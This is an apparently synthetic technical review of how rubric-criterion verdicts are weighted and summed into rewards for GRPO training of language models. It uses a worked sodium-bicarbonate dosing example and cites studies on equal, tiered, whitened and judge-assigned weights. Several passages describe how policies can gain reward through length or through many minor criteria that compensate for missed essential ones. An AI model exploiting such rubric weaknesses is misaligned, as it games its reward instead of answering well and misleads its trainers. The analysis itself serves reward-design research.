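# Weighting Schemes for Combining Rubric Items into a Training Reward

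## How rubric verdicts become a training reward

A rubric is a list of criteria, which are statements about what a good answer should contain or avoid. AI developers now use rubrics to train language models. A second language model, the judge, reads an answer and gives a verdict on each criterion, usually 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. Training algorithms need a single number per answer, so developers have to combine the verdicts. They usually multiply each verdict by a weight assigned to its criterion and add up the results. Developers have several ways of choosing the weights, and a criterion's weight can be a poor guide to how strongly that criterion affects what the model learns.

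In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. Each answer receives a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on the code. No such program exists for questions about how to treat a patient, where an answer can give the right diagnosis but be vague about the dose.

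The older substitute for a checking program is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons. A rubric reward can be broken down by criterion, so a developer who sees a low score can look up which criterion the answer failed. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list this as one reason to use rubrics, along with the control developers gain over which qualities earn reward. Rubrics also cover checkable tasks because, as Gunjal and colleagues point out, a mathematics problem with a known answer is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion of weight 1.

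### The weighted sum

Write cⱼ for the verdict on criterion j and wⱼ for the weight of that criterion. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward r of a response as

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where both sums run over all the criteria in the rubric. The top of the fraction adds up the weights of the criteria that the response satisfies, and the bottom adds up all the weights. So r is the share of the available weight that the response earned, and with positive weights it lies between 0 and 1. The reason they give for dividing by the total is comparability: without it, a question with twenty criteria would hand out larger rewards than a question with seven.

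Some criteria describe a mistake, and a rubric writer may give such a criterion a negative weight, so that a response loses points when the judge finds the mistake. *RAR^2* (2026) and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) both include negative weights in the numerator of the fraction but not in the denominator. A flawless response therefore still scores 1, but a bad one can score below 0, in which case *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raises the reward to 0. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues avoided negative weights by wording penalties positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

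### A question about bicarbonate

Gunjal and colleagues released RaR-Medicine, a collection of about 20,000 medical questions, each with a rubric that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from a reference answer. In one question, a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is far too acidic). His base deficit, a measure of how much alkali the blood lacks, is 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. The task is to determine how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours.

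The usual formula multiplies the base deficit by the body weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm. The rubric has seven criteria, and the last three columns of the table show the verdicts for three invented responses, X, Y and Z.

| | Criterion | Tier | Points | X | Y | Z |
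|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identifies and applies the formula | Essential | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Explains why the first dose corrects only part of the deficit | Important | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | Shows the calculation steps | Important | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | Optional | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
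| F | Works the patient's own data into the explanation | Important | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G | Mentions the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 if omitted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X is terse. It states the formula, gives the result and recommends 150 mEq, with hardly a word of explanation. Y discusses the patient's blood values at length and writes out 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, but never states the formula behind those numbers and never settles on a dose. Z does everything that Y does and adds that doctors give only part of the amount at first to avoid complications. It does not tell the reader what those complications are, so it fails G along with the others. (A and D overlap a good deal, and a lenient judge might credit Y and Z with A as well. The verdicts here suppose a strict one.)

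The dataset words criterion G as a fault, so a response loses a point if the judge finds that it "does not mention" the risks. The table reverses the criterion, so a verdict of 1 means the response does mention them. This reversal adds the same constant to the numerator for every response, and the constant will cancel out below.

Suppose first that every criterion has a weight of 1. X satisfies two of the seven criteria, Y three and Z four, so their rewards are 2/7, 3/7 and 4/7. X gets the lowest reward even though it is the only response that tells a doctor how much to give.

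### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 2/7 affects the policy only once the training algorithm compares it with something. Much of the work on rubric rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems.

GRPO starts by sampling several responses to the same prompt from the policy, which form a rollout group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16. With 16 responses and seven criteria, the judge returns 112 verdicts per prompt. The weighted sum then turns each response's verdicts into a reward.

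Next the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so responses that scored above the mean get a positive result and those below it get a negative one. GRPO uses the mean as its estimate of the expected reward. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to make this estimate.

Finally GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how far they typically lie from the mean. The result is the advantage:

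Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation, defined as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The numbers below follow this definition, which Bay and Yearick (2026) use in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

For X, Y and Z the mean is 3/7, and the distances from it are −1/7, 0 and +1/7. The average of the squared distances is 2/147, whose square root is about 0.117. Dividing gives advantages of about −1.22 for X, 0 for Y and +1.22 for Z. (Some software averages the squares over one fewer response, which would give −1, 0 and +1. The order stays the same.)

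GRPO then assigns a response's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, and shifts the policy so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Two further terms keep each step small and hold the policy near its starting point, without changing the advantage. This signal is coarse, which matters for weighting, because seven verdicts have been reduced to one number. Every token of X receives −1.22, including the tokens that state the correct dose, and the policy gets no separate signal that A and B were right.

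When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets every advantage in such a group to zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt even though the judge has graded the responses.

### Changes to the weights that change nothing

GRPO compares responses only within a group, so some differences between weights have no effect on the policy. Two of these differences matter for any comparison of weighting schemes.

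Multiplying every weight in a rubric by the same positive number leaves all the advantages as they were. Weights of 10 in place of 1 would give X, Y and Z raw totals of 20, 30 and 40 instead of 2, 3 and 4, but the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, and the ratio stays put. *MO-GRPO* (2025) has the short general proof. Replace each reward R by aR + b, with a positive. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the new advantage is

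(aR + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (R − μ) / σ

which is the old one. *GDPO* (2026) gives a small numerical case, in which the reward pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) produce identical advantages. A scale from 1 to 5 and a scale from 10 to 50 are therefore the same scale to GRPO. Only the ratios between weights count.

The other change concerns a criterion that has the same verdict for every response. No response satisfies G, so G adds nothing to any of the three totals. If all three satisfied it, it would add the same amount to each. In either case, changing its weight from 1 to 100 would not change any response's advantage. Tyagi and colleagues start from this observation in designing their method because they find such criteria to be very common in real training. They call a criterion dead when no response in the group satisfies it and saturated when every response does.

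The form of the sum determines whether these results depend on dividing by the standard deviation. Tyagi and colleagues write the standard rubric reward as a raw sum, while Gunjal and colleagues divide the sum by the total weight. The table shows which operation cancels each change.

| Change to the weights | Raw sum, Σ wⱼcⱼ | Normalized sum, Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all of them by one constant | Division by the standard deviation | Division by the total weight, before GRPO begins |
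| Change the weight of a criterion on which all responses agree | Subtraction of the mean | Subtraction of the mean and division by the standard deviation |

The bottom right cell is surprising. Raising the weight of G, which no response met, from 1 to 5 while leaving the other six weights at 1 increases the total weight from 7 to 11. The normalized rewards fall to 2/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Subtracting the mean now gives −1/11, 0 and +1/11 instead of −1/7, 0 and +1/7, so the distances from the mean shrink by more than a third. Dividing by the standard deviation restores −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

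This matters because some methods don't divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. The objection to dividing is that a small standard deviation inflates small differences between responses, so questions that are far too easy or far too hard gain influence over the update. With the division, X, Y and Z would receive exactly the same advantages if their rewards were 0, 1/2 and 1. However, the division does not make all prompts count equally. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of GRPO's update on a prompt is still proportional to the standard deviation, σ. Without the division it is proportional to σ², which more strongly favours groups with a mix of right and wrong responses. A developer who trains with Dr. GRPO on normalized sums should expect the weight of a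 dead criterion to reduce the influence of its whole question on the update. With plain GRPO the developer can ignore that weight. Plain GRPO also makes dividing by the total weight redundant for computing advantages, since that total is the same for every response in a group.

When rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation, a criterion's weight matters only if other criteria also vary within the group. *ViRA* (2026) works out the case in which one response in a group of N scores lower than all the others, which tie. The lower response's advantage is −√(N − 1), however small the shortfall. For example, if fifteen of 16 responses earn identical verdicts and the last differs only in missing one more criterion, that response receives −√15, about −3.87, and the others receive about +0.26 each. These values are the same whether the missed criterion is an essential safety check or an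 optional remark about style.

The second result can fail when an implementation cuts rewards off at 0, which is common. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does this. In the pure formula, a heavy penalty that every response incurs doesn't change the advantages, but with the cut-off it can remove the training signal. Suppose G has its original negative wording and a weight of −1, and the other six criteria keep a weight of 1. All three responses lose a point, the positive weights total 6, and the rewards are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, with the usual advantages. At a weight of −3, the rewards before the cut-off are −1/6, 0 and 1/6. The cut-off raises X to 0, level with Y, and the advantages become −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. At −4, all three rewards are 0 and the group has no effect on training.

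When two or more criteria vary, the ratios between their weights can affect which response ranks higher. *MO-GRPO* also proves that scaling the parts of a summed reward by different factors can reverse which of two responses GRPO prefers. In the bicarbonate example, X overtakes Z exactly when the weights of A and B together exceed those of C, D, E and F together. Most of the disagreement between weighting schemes is over whether inequalities of this kind hold.

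### Where weights come from, and what they multiply

Five schemes for setting the weights recur in the literature. Equal weights count every criterion once, as in the scores above. With importance tiers, a language model labels each criterion and the developer assigns a number to each label. Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. Expert point values are set by specialists, as in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, where each physician-written criterion carries between −10 and 10 points according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). A weighted tree splits a large task into branches and sub-branches, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses such a tree to judge whether AI agents can replicate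 research papers. Fitted weights come from a statistical procedure. For example, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) fits weights that make the reward agree with a known ranking of responses.

All five supply values for wⱼ, but none determines how to combine the verdicts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two choices as separate levels, so any source of weights can go with any method of combining. This separation is useful because people sometimes blame the weights for a problem caused by summing the verdicts.

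Compensation is the main such fault. In any sum, a response can make up for a failed criterion by satisfying others. Z misses both essential criteria and still scores higher than X because it satisfies four lesser ones. With larger weights on A and B, a response loses more points for missing them, but it can still recover those points if the rubric has enough minor criteria.

Other ways of combining the verdicts address the problem directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) computes a weighted sum and then sets it to zero if the response fails any essential criterion. Under that rule, with every weight in the example still at 1, Y and Z drop to 0 while X keeps its 2/7. The advantages become +1.41 for X and −0.71 for each of the others, which reverses the order. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and return one overall score, so there is no sum to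 compute.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses an intermediate scheme. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a response earns a group's combined weight only if it satisfies every criterion in that group. Suppose B (the dose) and C (the reason for it) form one group, and the other criteria stand alone. X has the dose without the reason and Z has the reason without the dose, so neither earns anything for that group. The rewards are 1/7 for X and 3/7 for both Y and Z. Z no longer scores higher than Y, but X is still last. The group scores are still added together, so D, E and F can still outweigh a correct formula.

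## Equal weights

With equal weights, the reward is the share of the criteria that a response satisfies. Whoever writes the rubric still decides how much each topic matters by choosing how many criteria to give it. If three of seven criteria concern the calculation, the calculation accounts for three sevenths of the reward.

### Splitting a criterion

Criterion D of the bicarbonate rubric requires the calculation steps. An author who prefers finer checks could replace it with three criteria: the response puts the patient's base deficit into the formula, puts his weight into the formula, and writes out the multiplication. X fails all three because it shows no working, while Y and Z satisfy all three. The author could instead split criterion B, which covers the dose, into three: the response commits to a first dose, sets it at about 150 mEq, and spreads it over four hours. Only X satisfies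 these.

| Rubric | | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reward | 2/7 | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| | Advantage | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| D split into three | Reward | 2/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| | Advantage | −1.37 | +0.39 | +0.98 |
| B split into three | Reward | 4/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 |
| | Advantage | +0.71 | −1.41 | +0.71 |

Splitting D has the same effect as giving it a weight of 3. Y, which never settles on a dose, goes from a neutral to a positive advantage, so GRPO now makes responses like it more likely. Splitting B moves X from last place to a tie for first. All three versions of the rubric have the same medical content. Gunjal and colleagues have a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question, and with equal weights the importance of each topic would depend on how many criteria the model splits it into.

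Equal weights also make a style point count as much as a safety point. A response loses a seventh of the reward if it leaves out the dose, and the same amount if it leaves out the remark that a base deficit of 40 is severe. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores below a wrong one with a heading and a friendly closing.

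One remedy is to fix each topic's weight before dividing it among criteria. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria in categories with fixed weights, so adding criteria to a category divides its weight further but doesn't increase it. Under that rule, the three parts of D would get a third of a point each, and the scores of X, Y and Z would not change. The benchmark's weights for single criteria range from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for an accurate final calculation. Equal weights would give each about 0.78%. However, somebody has to choose the category weights, and the benchmark's designers set theirs by judgment.

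### Counting the same thing twice

Overlapping criteria have the same effect as a split, though the overlap is usually unintended. If the judge accepted the line 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 as evidence for both A (the formula) and D (the steps), that line would earn two points, and Y would score 4/7 and Z 5/7. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, a response about longer opening hours covers both benefits and drawbacks but loses to a less informative one whose single recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

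Deleting duplicates is the obvious fix, but it isn't clear how similar two criteria must be before one is deleted. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria in several roles, then uses a program to remove only those with identical wording. It keeps near-duplicates on the grounds that a point raised independently by several roles is probably important. That is a fair argument for letting the number of near-duplicates act as a weight, but it depends on the roles being independent, and a single model playing all of them may repeat itself.

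Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, correct for overlap statistically. They need to, because their method splits criteria on purpose. Whenever more than two of eight sample responses satisfy a criterion, a language model breaks it into finer ones, and the average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Their analysis treats each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two responses is better. They derive an upper bound on the chance that the weighted vote goes wrong, and the bound falls as this ratio rises:

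(wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Here w is the list of weights, μ measures how informative each criterion is, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the votes' errors, which measures how much the errors vary together. Suppose three criteria are equally informative, with error variance 1, and two of them are near copies of each other. Equal weights give a ratio of about 9/5 = 1.8 (in units of μ²). Halving the weight of each copy raises the ratio to about 4/2 = 2.

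In practice nobody knows μ, so Shen and colleagues use only the correlations. They set the weights to Σ^(−1/2) times a list of ones, which is called whitening. In the three-criterion example, whitening gives each copy a weight of about 0.71, so the two copies together count 1.41 times as much as the third criterion instead of twice as much. They tested this on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a set of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. With GPT-4o as judge and the same criteria, equal weights picked the better response 70.0% of the time and whitened weights 73.3%, a difference of about a dozen pairs. The gains with another judge and another benchmark were similar, between 2.5 and 3.7 points.

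Yang and colleagues compared the two schemes by training three small policies with GRPO. On BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended answers, whitening raised the final score from 61.5 to 64.2 for the first policy, from 71.8 to 72.5 for the second and from 77.7 to 79.2 for the third. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, whitening slightly lowered the second policy's win rate, from 56.2% to 55.5%. Weights derived from pairwise comparisons of importance did better than both schemes, though equal weights also improved every policy over its starting point.

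### The statistical case for equal weights

These gaps are smaller than the Paris example suggests, and psychologists found something similar decades ago. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes data on 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon whose teachers had rated their performance. The predictors were an entrance examination score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Regression weights, fitted on half the students and tested on the rest, gave predictions that correlated .38 with the ratings, compared with .48 for equal weights.

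Fitted weights can do worse in this way because they partly reflect chance features of the sample they were fitted to. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from data. Dawes puts the break-even point at 15 to 20 cases per predictor, and his other examples roughly agree. For predicting grades from ten measures of 90 students, equal weights scored .60 and fitted weights .57. For distinguishing neurosis from psychosis using 11 test scores from 861 patients, equal weights scored .34 and fitted weights .46.

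Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argues that equal weights lose little even when the true weights are known. Wainer considers k uncorrelated predictors, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with true coefficients uniformly distributed between .25 and .75, and replaces every coefficient with .5. An error of γ in a coefficient reduces the explained share of the outcome's variance by γ². The average of γ² is 0.5²/12 = 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48. The paper prints k/96 because its integral omits the density of the uniform distribution. For three predictors, the expected loss is about 6% of the variance, compared with the 81% that the true coefficients would explain on average. The theorem doesn't extend to long lists, because with four uncorrelated predictors, coefficients of this size would on average explain more than 100% of the variance, which is impossible.

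For longer lists the argument rests on correlation. Wainer cites a 1938 result by Samuel Wilks that, with enough positively correlated predictors, almost any weights give the same predictions, provided that every predictor points the right way. The two-predictor case shows why the sign of the correlation matters. Let P and Q be standardized predictors with correlation r. The totals P + 2Q and 2P + Q then correlate at

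(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

Suppose two designers combine the same two standardized predictors, one weighting them 2:1 and the other 1:2. When the correlation between the predictors, r, is 0, the two composites correlate at .80, the value Dawes gives. That correlation rises to .93 at r = .5 and drops to .50 at r = −.5. At r = −.8 it is zero, so the two designers would get unrelated rankings.

A similar formula compares equal with unequal weights. If k criteria all have the same variance and the same correlation r with one another, the weighted total correlates with the plain total at

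1 / √(1 + v²(1 − r) / (1 + (k − 1)r))

where v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The point values in the bicarbonate rubric, with the pitfall reversed, have a v of about 0.42. The two totals would correlate at .98 if r were .3, at .92 if r were 0 and at .82 if r were −.1. So with moderately unequal weights and no strong trade-offs, equal weights reproduce most of the ranking.

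Dawes also describes a practical advantage of equal weights, which is that people who disagree about weights may all accept them. In the 1970s, Denver's policymakers could not agree on how to weight three properties of police bullets: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Two researchers weighted the three equally, and all sides accepted the resulting choice of bullet. But the two risks were almost perfectly correlated across bullets, so equal weights gave two thirds of the total to what was nearly a single consideration. This double counting probably mattered little, because all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. The same applies to responses. Z satisfies everything that Y does and C as well, so no positive weights can put Y ahead. Weights affect the order only in cases like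 X against Z, where each satisfies something that the other fails.

*Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies* (Newman, 1977) disputes the case for equal weights. In its computer simulations, equal weights beat ordinary regression only when the true coefficients were all positive and fairly similar and the sample had fewer than about 50 cases. Newman considered these conditions very restricted and recommended ridge regression, a variant that stabilizes the fitted weights when predictors are correlated.

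### Responses from a single policy

The small-sample argument also applies well to rubrics written for one question. At 15 to 20 cases per predictor, fitting seven weights for the bicarbonate question would take 105 to 140 responses of known quality. A rollout group of 16 has about two responses per criterion, and their true quality is unknown. Hand-assigned weights are noisy too. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), a panel of five rated how necessary each criterion was in 60 rubrics written by human experts. In the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the experts' weights had an average rank correlation of only about .20 with the panel's ratings, and the correlation was negative in ten.

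It is less certain that better responses score higher on every criterion. Shen and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wrote rubrics from the question alone, judgments using those rubrics were correct on 42.9% of JudgeBench pairs, which is below chance and below GPT-4o's 55.6% without a rubric. Accuracy rose to 66.8% when GPT-4o could see sample responses while writing the rubric. This 24-point gain is far larger than any from reweighting, which fits Dawes's view that choosing the right variables matters more than weighting them.

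The doubtful assumption is that the items correlate positively. Measures of students correlate because strong students tend to do well on most of them. The responses in a rollout group all come from one model answering one question, so they differ little in general ability and often differ mainly in how they use their space. X used its few words for the formula and the dose, while Y and Z used theirs for explanation. Across these three responses, the verdicts on A and D have a correlation of −1. Correlations in real groups will seldom be that extreme, but a length limit tends to make them more negative because words used for one criterion are not available for another.

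Without a length limit, the correlation between criteria may well be positive because of length alone. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans, and in early experiments the plans grew much longer. They explain that a longer plan is more likely to address more of the criteria, and that judges favour length anyway. If length raises all the verdicts together, equal and unequal weights will produce the same ranking, but both will reward length.

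Training also changes the population of responses, which Dawes and Wainer could treat as fixed. A correlation of .92 between two totals describes the responses that the policy writes now. GRPO then moves the policy towards responses that score well on one of the totals, and the two totals may agree less on the new responses. In the bicarbonate example, equal weights discourage X. If the policy stops writing responses like X, A and B become dead criteria until some response satisfies them again. But if the policy first learns to satisfy D, E and F in every response, those criteria saturate, and X then beats Z by two criteria to one.

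Dawes's equal weights apply to standardized variables, and he calls adding raw scores on incomparable scales "nonsensical". Rubric verdicts all run from 0 to 1 but are not standardized. Some vary more than others, so criteria with equal weights can still contribute unequally to the ranking.

### Training methods that use a plain average

It is unclear how common plain averages are in training. Yang and colleagues call equal weighting common, but their examples include checklists such as CheckEval, meant mainly for evaluation. Shan and Shao tabulate 19 training methods and list none as using a plain average, although some of their labels are too brief to rule it out.

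Goel and colleagues weight ten criteria equally, so the reward is the fraction that a plan satisfies, minus a penalty if the plan exceeds a length limit. Their method of building rubrics removes much of the reason for unequal weights. A language model first extracts 15 criteria from a published paper, instructed to include only "must-have" features and no trivial details, and a second model keeps the ten best, chosen partly for diversity. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also follows all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals.

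*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) also averages, but over one list of rules for every prompt. A language model extracts the rules from its own reasoning about why people preferred some responses to others, then merges similar ones. Merging shrinks the list to 1–2% of its original size and removes most of the double counting. The rule reward r is the share of the K remaining rules that a response satisfies.

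In training, Wang and Xiong add 10r − 7.5 to the score from an ordinary reward model. The 7.5 has no effect on the advantages, but the 10 does, because it multiplies only one part of the sum and so weights the rules as a whole against the reward model. Each rule adds up to 10/K, so adding a rule to the list would reduce the weight of all the others. The judge also marks a rule as satisfied only if the response is concise, so a rambling response can fail every rule. This gives conciseness far more influence than any single rule, despite the equal weights. The trained model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 21.6%, compared with 15.1% without the rules. The small-sample defence of equal weights is weaker here, because a developer with a shared list can fit weights on tens of thousands of human or AI preferences.

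Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy with equal weights on a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. It did worse than policies trained on question-specific rubrics, which they attribute to the generic criteria missing what each question requires. The equal weights probably did not cause the gap, since removing the importance labels from question-specific rubrics did not lower the trained policy's score.

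## Importance tiers assigned by a language model

A language model can assign each criterion an importance tier while writing the rubric, which takes almost no extra work. Gunjal and colleagues got equally good results without these labels, but whether that counts against tiers depends on how they used the labels to compute the reward.

### Turning labels into numbers

Gunjal and colleagues ask a model to write rubrics whose criteria a non-expert could check without looking anything up. Each criterion has a short title, a one-sentence description that opens with its tier, and a point value. Their instructions define essential criteria, worth 5 points, as critical facts or safety checks without which a response is "invalid". Important criteria, worth 3 or 4 points, cover key reasoning, completeness and clarity. Optional criteria, worth 1 or 2, add style or depth. Pitfalls, worth −1 or −2,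 are common mistakes and omissions on the question.

When they compute a weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues ignore the points and convert the labels to weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. They call this a simple default. The 0.7 and 0.3 happen to be the midpoints of the point ranges divided by five, but the same calculation would give 0.3 for pitfall. An earlier version of the paper used 0.8 for pitfall.

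In the bicarbonate rubric, the tier weights sum to 5.3. X satisfies the two essential criteria and scores 2.0. Y scores 1.7 for D, E and F, and Z scores 2.4.

| Weights | | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Reward | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
| | Advantage | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| Tiers | Reward | 0.377 | 0.321 | 0.453 |
| | Advantage | −0.12 | −1.16 | +1.28 |

The tiers improve the ranking by putting X ahead of Y, which never settles on a dose. However, Z still scores highest, even though it doesn't settle on a dose either. With the other tiers unchanged, X would overtake Z if an essential criterion were worth more than 1.2 or if an important one were worth less than about 0.57.

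In RaR-Medicine, 31% of the criteria are essential, 34% important, 22% optional and 13% pitfalls. The tier weights raise the essential criteria's share of the total weight from 31% to about 42%. On a rubric with this mix, a response that misses every essential criterion could still receive about 58% of the reward, even though it is invalid by the definition in the instructions.

These tier weights differ only mildly from equal weights. In the bicarbonate rubric, their standard deviation is 0.30 times their mean. If the criteria were uncorrelated and equally variable, the tiered total would correlate at .96 with a plain count, by the formula in the previous section. These particular weights are therefore unlikely to have a large effect.

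An importance label can act as a condition instead of a weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses labels written by models, and sets the summed score to zero when a response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. Policies trained this way on images and text averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, while policies rewarded only for a correct final answer averaged 76.4% to 77.4%. The method also changed how the judge checks criteria and rescaled the scores within each rollout group, so the labels may account for little of the gain.

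### A weighted sum against one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses. They tried two ways of turning a labelled rubric into a reward.

The explicit version is the weighted sum with the tier numbers. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the tier labels, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The judge's instructions don't mention tiers, so the judge decides how much weight to give a label like "essential". The instructions do ask for lower ratings when a response violates several criteria, which if anything encourages the judge to count violations.

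An earlier version of the paper gives these results for the trained policies. The HealthBench column covers 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Reward during training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Rating against the reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Generic criteria, equal weights | 24.7% | 34.9% |
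| Tiered sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Tiered sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Overall score, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Overall score, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

On HealthBench, the overall score beat the tiered sum by 5.5 points with one set of rubrics and 2.2 with the other. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the criteria for a given question better than fixed, hand-set weights do. That may be right, but the two methods differ in more than their weights. A judge that rates the whole response can also give partial credit and penalize faults that the rubric omits. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap, if any, better hand-set weights would have closed.

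The science results are hard to draw conclusions from. Scores varied between repeated evaluations, with standard deviations of up to 5 points, and the policy trained on tiered sums of GPT-4o's criteria scored 30.3%, the same as before training. The earlier version of the paper reported that the best rubric method had relative gains over ratings without a rubric of up to 28% on HealthBench and 13% on GPQA-Diamond. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Gunjal and colleagues reported these gains as 31% and 7%.

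### Deleting the labels

Gunjal and colleagues trained additional policies on rubrics with parts removed to find out which parts matter, and tested them on the same 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The figures differ between the two versions of the paper.

| Rubric | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria, with labels | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without labels | 37.6% | 38.8% |
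| Without pitfalls | 38.4% | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 35.6% | 34.9% |

These runs used the implicit method, so the second row shows the effect of removing the words "essential" and "optional" from the criteria the judge read. A judge can probably infer from the criteria alone whether "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" matters more than "interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis". The experiment suggests that the judge didn't need the labels. It doesn't test whether weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 beat weights of 1, 1 and 1 in a sum.

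The 1.6-point advantage for unlabelled rubrics is also too small to be good evidence that they work better. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1 point, not counting random variation between training runs. The paper's other results also suggest that a gap this small could be due to chance. In the earlier version, a policy trained with apparently the same recipe as the top row scored 35.9% in another comparison. When Gunjal and colleagues used Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters as judges, the policies scored 26.7%, 25.0% and 26.2% respectively, so the smallest judge produced the best policy. The order of the top three rows also changed between versions of the paper.

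The bottom row is more believable, since rubrics with only essential criteria came last both times. On the bicarbonate question, such a rubric would give X full marks and Y and Z none, so training would not favor Z over Y for including the explanation. HealthBench's own criteria, which physicians wrote, presumably reward many such details.

The content of the criteria seems to matter more than their importance labels. The trained policy scored 35.9% when the model wrote the rubric with access to a reference answer, and 32.0% when it wrote the rubric without one. Human-written rubrics gave 34.8%.

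### Asking for a number

A model can also give each item a number instead of a tier. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this for general instructions in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They first collect responses of varying quality from four small models. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists ways a response could fail, phrases them as yes-or-no questions, and gives each an importance from 0 to 100.

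The same large model scores each response on each item, also from 0 to 100. Because single scores are noisy, Viswanathan and colleagues average 25 of them per item. If a short program can check an item exactly, for example by testing whether a sentence contains a given word, they average the program's result with the model's score. The response's total is the mean of its item scores, weighted by importance.

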